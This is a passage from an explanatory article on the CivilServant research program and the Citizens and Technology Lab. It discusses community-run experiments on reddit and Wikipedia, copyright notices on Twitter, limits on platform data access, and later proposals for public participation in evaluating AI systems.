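The r/science experiment provides evidence, and moderators decide what to do with it, which is the division of labor that Campbell wanted. A team that wants more newcomers has a good reason to post the rules, while a team that is already struggling to keep up with removals might decide against it.

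Members can also reasonably question the wording. The r/science message combined a list of rules, a threat of removal and the number of moderators, and an experiment with only one message cannot show which part mattered. This limitation is important because a different message in a different kind of discussion, the AMAs, seemed to drive newcomers away. Matias offered to help subreddits compare messages in further experiments. The AMA results are also a reason not to assume that a result from r/science will hold in other communities, since it may not hold even in all of r/science's own discussions.

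The voting message could be criticized as censorship, because moderators had decided to leave an article up but were suggesting that readers might downvote it out of sight. One can fairly answer that the message asked people to downvote only what they could not verify, and that they were free to ignore it. But moderators had chosen which news sites would get the message, and a reader who trusted one of those sites would have reason to ask how they chose.

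The r/worldnews moderators also had to decide how long to trust the result, given what had happened on December 6. Matias suggested that if they adopted a message, they could keep withholding it from a few randomly chosen discussions. Comparing discussions with and without the message would show whether it had stopped working or had started to promote the stories it was meant to check.

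## What did the research program become after 2017?

After finishing the thesis, Matias turned CivilServant into a nonprofit. Global Voices, an international organization of bloggers, journalists and activists, hosted the nonprofit in its early years. According to Joho the Blog, Matias wanted CivilServant to be independent because platforms have a strong incentive to protect their reputations.

In January 2018 the nonprofit held a two-day summit at the MIT Media Lab. CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet* describes a public session for about a hundred people, where moderators from r/science and r/worldnews talked about their experiments. A moderator of a politics community with 3 million members described a third project, on reducing partisan conflict. Roughly 55 people then attended a private workshop, including about 25 who moderated 60 of the largest communities on the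 internet. They came up with 22 kinds of study, on subjects including moderators' mental health and the effects of AI moderation. The aim was to plan the next 50 to 100 studies; Campbell had imagined 100 local experiments in five years.

Matias took the project with him to Princeton and then, in 2019, to Cornell. The project introduced its new name, the Citizens and Technology Lab, at a second summit that November, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Citizens and Technology Summit 2019*. Its software is still called CivilServant.

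### Did communities repeat one another's experiments?

Matias claims in the thesis that community experiments "can scale policy evaluation". That depends on communities testing one another's findings. One objection to the r/science study is that few communities resemble r/science, which has a very large team of moderators. Posting the rules in a small gaming forum might do nothing or drive people away.

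A bigger study of r/science would not answer this, because it would make the estimate for r/science more precise without measuring how the effect varies between subreddits. Suppose that posting the rules raises compliance by 8 percentage points in the average subreddit, but the effect varies between subreddits with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, posting the rules would lower compliance in about one subreddit in six.

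Matias wrote in 2019 that other communities might get different results, and that he had created CivilServant so that they could run their own experiments "rather than take our word for it". Matias and Mou had reported in 2018 that the first experiments informed "replications by communities and platforms". This is encouraging, but a replication can contradict the study that inspired it. A company's replication is also less useful to the public if the company keeps the results to itself.

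CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, a call for volunteers apparently from spring 2019, was the clearest attempt to test the findings elsewhere. It invited subreddits to repeat the rule-posting and fact-checking studies on terms much like those of the original experiments, and moderators would also help interpret the results. If enough subreddits had joined, the researchers could have estimated how much the effects vary across subreddits.

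No published outcome of this call can be found. The Citizens and Technology Lab listed eleven projects that had used the software by October 2025, and described none of them as a replication of either study. Too few subreddits may have applied, or some may have run the experiments and nobody wrote them up. Unpublished replications would be worse for anyone relying on the original results, because they may include failures.

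The lab also does not seem to have built the self-service version that the CivilServant team once hoped for. Anyone can use the code for free, but adding a new kind of intervention requires writing Python functions, and researchers still analyze the data.

Better software could take over much of this work, but interpreting the results would still be hard. An automatic report on the r/worldnews study would probably have shown the moderators no effect of the fact-checking message on rankings, because only Matias's later analysis accounted for competition between articles. A self-service system would also need a way to review the ethics of experiments that no researcher had helped design.

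### Thanking Wikipedia editors

Much of the later work moved from reddit to Wikipedia, where volunteers also do most of the governing. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded this work with a $233,000 grant, *Software for Participatory Randomized Trials with Wikimedia Communities*, which ran from April 2018 to July 2019.

Wikipedia has a button that lets one editor privately thank another for an edit. An earlier study found that people who received thanks became more active soon afterward. But the study was observational, meaning the researchers did not control who was thanked. People who are already editing a lot have more edits to be thanked for, so the recipients might have been more active even without the thanks.

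CAT Lab met with community leaders, decided with them to study thanks, and ran a randomized trial on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias. The software identified people who had recently made good edits and randomly assigned them to two groups. It showed one group's edits to experienced volunteers, who decided whether to send thanks. Bayer (2020) reports 334 of these volunteers in *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia*.

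Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) reported the first results, which covered 15,558 editors. Organizing volunteers to thank people raised the share still active after two weeks by 2 percentage points on average. On the Arabic Wikipedia, it rose from 11 to 13 percent. People in the group chosen for thanks also sent 43 percent more thanks to others. The researchers found no effect on the time people spent editing over six weeks, and thought any effect they had missed was very likely under three minutes a week.

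The Citizens and Technology Lab's latest account, *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026), differs from its earlier one. The new account gives preliminary results in which people chosen to receive thanks sent 61 percent more thanks and also spent more time editing. It does not explain the difference, and the study is still under review almost six years after the first announcement. Both accounts found that thanks keep people active for longer and lead them to thank others, so those findings are more secure than the one about editing time.

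According to the 2026 account, volunteers thanked over 2,700 people. If this refers to the original sample, only a little over a third of the roughly 7,800 people chosen for thanks received any. The 2-point increase would then be an average that includes many people nobody thanked. If thanks affected only those who received them, the increase among those people would be nearly 6 points (2 ÷ 0.35). The effect in Campbell's study of lawyers for arrested juveniles was diluted in the same way.

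A second randomized experiment tested whether sending thanks helps the sender. Experienced editors on three of the Wikipedias either thanked four people or did routine work. The researchers expected sending thanks to make editors do more to support others and feel better about their own contributions, but found no clear effect on either (p = 0.74 and 0.065). This result is useful to a community that might otherwise organize a thanking campaign to improve tired volunteers' morale.

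The thanks trial partly answers the objection about generality, because it tested one idea in four communities at once. But a single team ran all four tests, and no independent team has checked the result. Communities also influenced whether such studies went ahead. Bayer mentions that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University withdrew a similar project, on rewards for Wikipedia editors, in early 2019 after editors on the English Wikipedia resisted it.

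The lab also worked with WikiLovesAfrica, which recruits people across Africa to contribute photographs to Wikipedia. In 2019 the lab tested sending reminders to former contributors. It reports that these experiments brought back 70 experienced contributors and led to over two thousand photographs that would not have appeared that year. It also reports that other projects have since used what it learned about recruitment. This reuse is closer to Campbell's picture of one town borrowing another's idea, though Campbell wanted the borrower to test the idea again.

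### Copyright notices on Twitter

Copyright owners use software to search Twitter for material that infringes their rights and to send legal notices demanding its removal. Matias wanted to know whether these notices also discourage people from posting legal material. A randomized trial was not an option, because researchers could not reasonably send people legal threats at random.

CivilServant instead followed real notices as they appeared in Lumen, an archive at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Joho the Blog, Matias found that people posted less per day after receiving a notice and that their posting kept falling throughout the 42 days he studied. He suggested that they might be afraid or newly aware of being watched.

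This part of the research was observational, so the notices may not have caused the whole decline. People who post a lot for a few weeks are more likely to receive a notice during those weeks, and would probably slow down afterward even without one. That would explain an initial drop better than one that continued for six weeks, but the finding is still weaker evidence of cause than the thanks trial. Matias was also testing a remedy, automatic messages that told people about their rights and surveillance, but had no results in October 2017.

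### Who controls access to the data?

CivilServant told moderators in 2018 that its software worked without permission from technology companies. This was true in that no company had to approve each study, but the software depends on a site's programming interface, which the site's owner can restrict or close.

Twitter announced such restrictions in February 2023. Matias said in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow Alumnus and Assistant Professor at Cornell University* that the restrictions harmed the work of hundreds, if not thousands, of scholars and students. He had already helped found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research because companies kept citing privacy and ethics as reasons to stop research they found inconvenient. The coalition spent much of 2023 on campaigns and legal action to defend researchers.

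The CivilServant software survived. The lab wrote in October 2025 that the software had supported nearly continuous research for almost a decade and had kept working while other research tools ran into severe restrictions. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civil Servant* (2021), a directory entry last changed in March 2026, marks the project as "put to rest", but it links to the old nonprofit's website and may refer to that organization rather than the software. The lab credits the software's resilience to the communities that helped design it. The software may also have lasted because its bot uses the same permissions as the bots moderators rely on every day, and reddit could not remove those permissions without making moderators' unpaid work much harder.

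Restrictions on data also make it harder to check published research. Matias, Waldrip and Lazer (2026), in *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, looked at studies of technology platforms in three general scientific journals. They found that other researchers could repeat only 26 percent of them today. Another 34 percent relied on special arrangements with companies, so nobody can repeat them without the company's permission. These figures measure whether a study could be run again, not whether its results would hold up. Studies that used programming interfaces, automated collection from web pages or nonprofit platforms were much easier to repeat, which supports Matias's decision to work without company partnerships. Working independently does not solve the problem, however, because companies can close those interfaces too.

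Researchers have proposed several ways to test interventions without relying on the companies. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a workshop of 31 experts. Julia Kamin had been CivilServant's research manager.

The paper lists experiments with online communities as one method, but gives more attention to browser extensions, which change what a volunteer sees on a site such as Facebook. An extension can hide hostile posts for some volunteers but not others. Researchers can use extensions without the platform's cooperation, but they are expensive to maintain, do not work inside phone apps and reach only people willing to install them. The paper suggests that a research center could maintain a shared extension and a standing panel of volunteers.

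In *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues propose running experiments on social networks whose parts outsiders can replace. On Bluesky, which is built on an open protocol, independent researchers can supply their own ranking system, moderation service or app. They could randomly assign people to different versions and compare the results. A community on Bluesky could therefore test a new ranking algorithm directly, whereas the r/worldnews moderators could influence reddit's algorithm only by influencing readers.

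That would remove one of the main limits on what communities can test. But the paper describes and illustrates a design for such experiments without reporting results, and it focuses mainly on giving independent researchers more control. Communities would still need a way to choose the questions and stop a study. Results from Bluesky may not hold on the much larger closed platforms, where most people would still be subject to algorithms that outsiders cannot change.

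### From platforms to AI

Matias's interest in AI grew out of the same problem as the r/worldnews study. Many AI systems respond to what people do, so testing the software alone cannot show how it will behave once people use it. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that different people can have very different experiences of the same system, and that scientists working alone may miss some of them.

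One later project put this into practice with about 155 students. A New York City law was meant to make employers publish bias audits of the algorithms they use to screen job applicants. The students, many of whom would soon face such algorithms themselves, checked whether employers were complying. Matias concluded that the law gave employers so much discretion that they were probably publishing only the most favorable audits. This was an observational study of compliance, so it could not show whether the law made hiring fairer.

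In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), Matias and Megan Price propose that people with direct experience of an AI system should help design evaluations of it, collect the data and interpret the results. Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. The thesis had argued for public involvement mainly on democratic grounds, whereas Matias and Price argue that it makes the science more accurate. Their argument is meant to persuade researchers who think public involvement is fair but fear it will lower their standards.

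HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), in which Price explains the paper, lists five areas where the public can help: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. In medical research, equipoise means genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better, and it is a common justification for a randomized trial.

Price's main example concerns measurement. The Chicago police had published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. After a lawsuit forced the release of the full text, the Invisible Institute, a Chicago nonprofit, organized hundreds of volunteers to read and categorize complaints. Researchers trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. They found that the police had often played down what people reported, for example by labeling as an improper search what volunteers categorized as sexual assault.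 Volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police had ignored missing persons reports, and this observation led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

The volunteers clearly found things that the official categories had hidden. Nobody compared them with trained researchers reading the same complaints, so it is less clear that the volunteers did better than researchers would have. Price concludes that public participation improves the science of AI. This is a causal claim, and one could test it by randomly assigning some evaluation teams to work with affected people and comparing the errors each team finds.

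The paper keeps the thesis's commitment to public involvement but relaxes the other two parts of the idea. It covers quantitative evaluation in general, so a randomized trial becomes one method among several. Affected people can contribute to studies that scientists run, whereas moderators could end a CivilServant experiment themselves. The broader approach makes sense because nobody needs a randomized trial to find out whether police summaries match the complaints. But a trial would still be the best way to learn whether a new AI moderator reduces harassment.

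More than a hundred people got in touch after reading the paper, and in July 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research announced a group for them (*Participatory AI Research Network*, 2026). The group holds monthly meetings where organizers, journalists, nonprofits and academics share ideas and help with one another's projects. At the June meeting, members presented nine projects they admired. Matias chose Turkopticon, which he said had helped inspire him to start the lab. It began as a browser plugin that let workers rate the people who hired them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

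The network does not require members to run causal tests, and the announcement describes none of the nine projects as a randomized trial. The announcement also proposes no system for members to repeat one another's studies, though regular meetings could make such repeats easier to arrange. Another project, the Workers' Algorithmic Observatory, helps drivers for companies such as Uber pool data about their work. Such data can show that drivers' pay fell after a company changed its algorithm, but drivers would need a suitable comparison group to tell how much of the fall the change caused.
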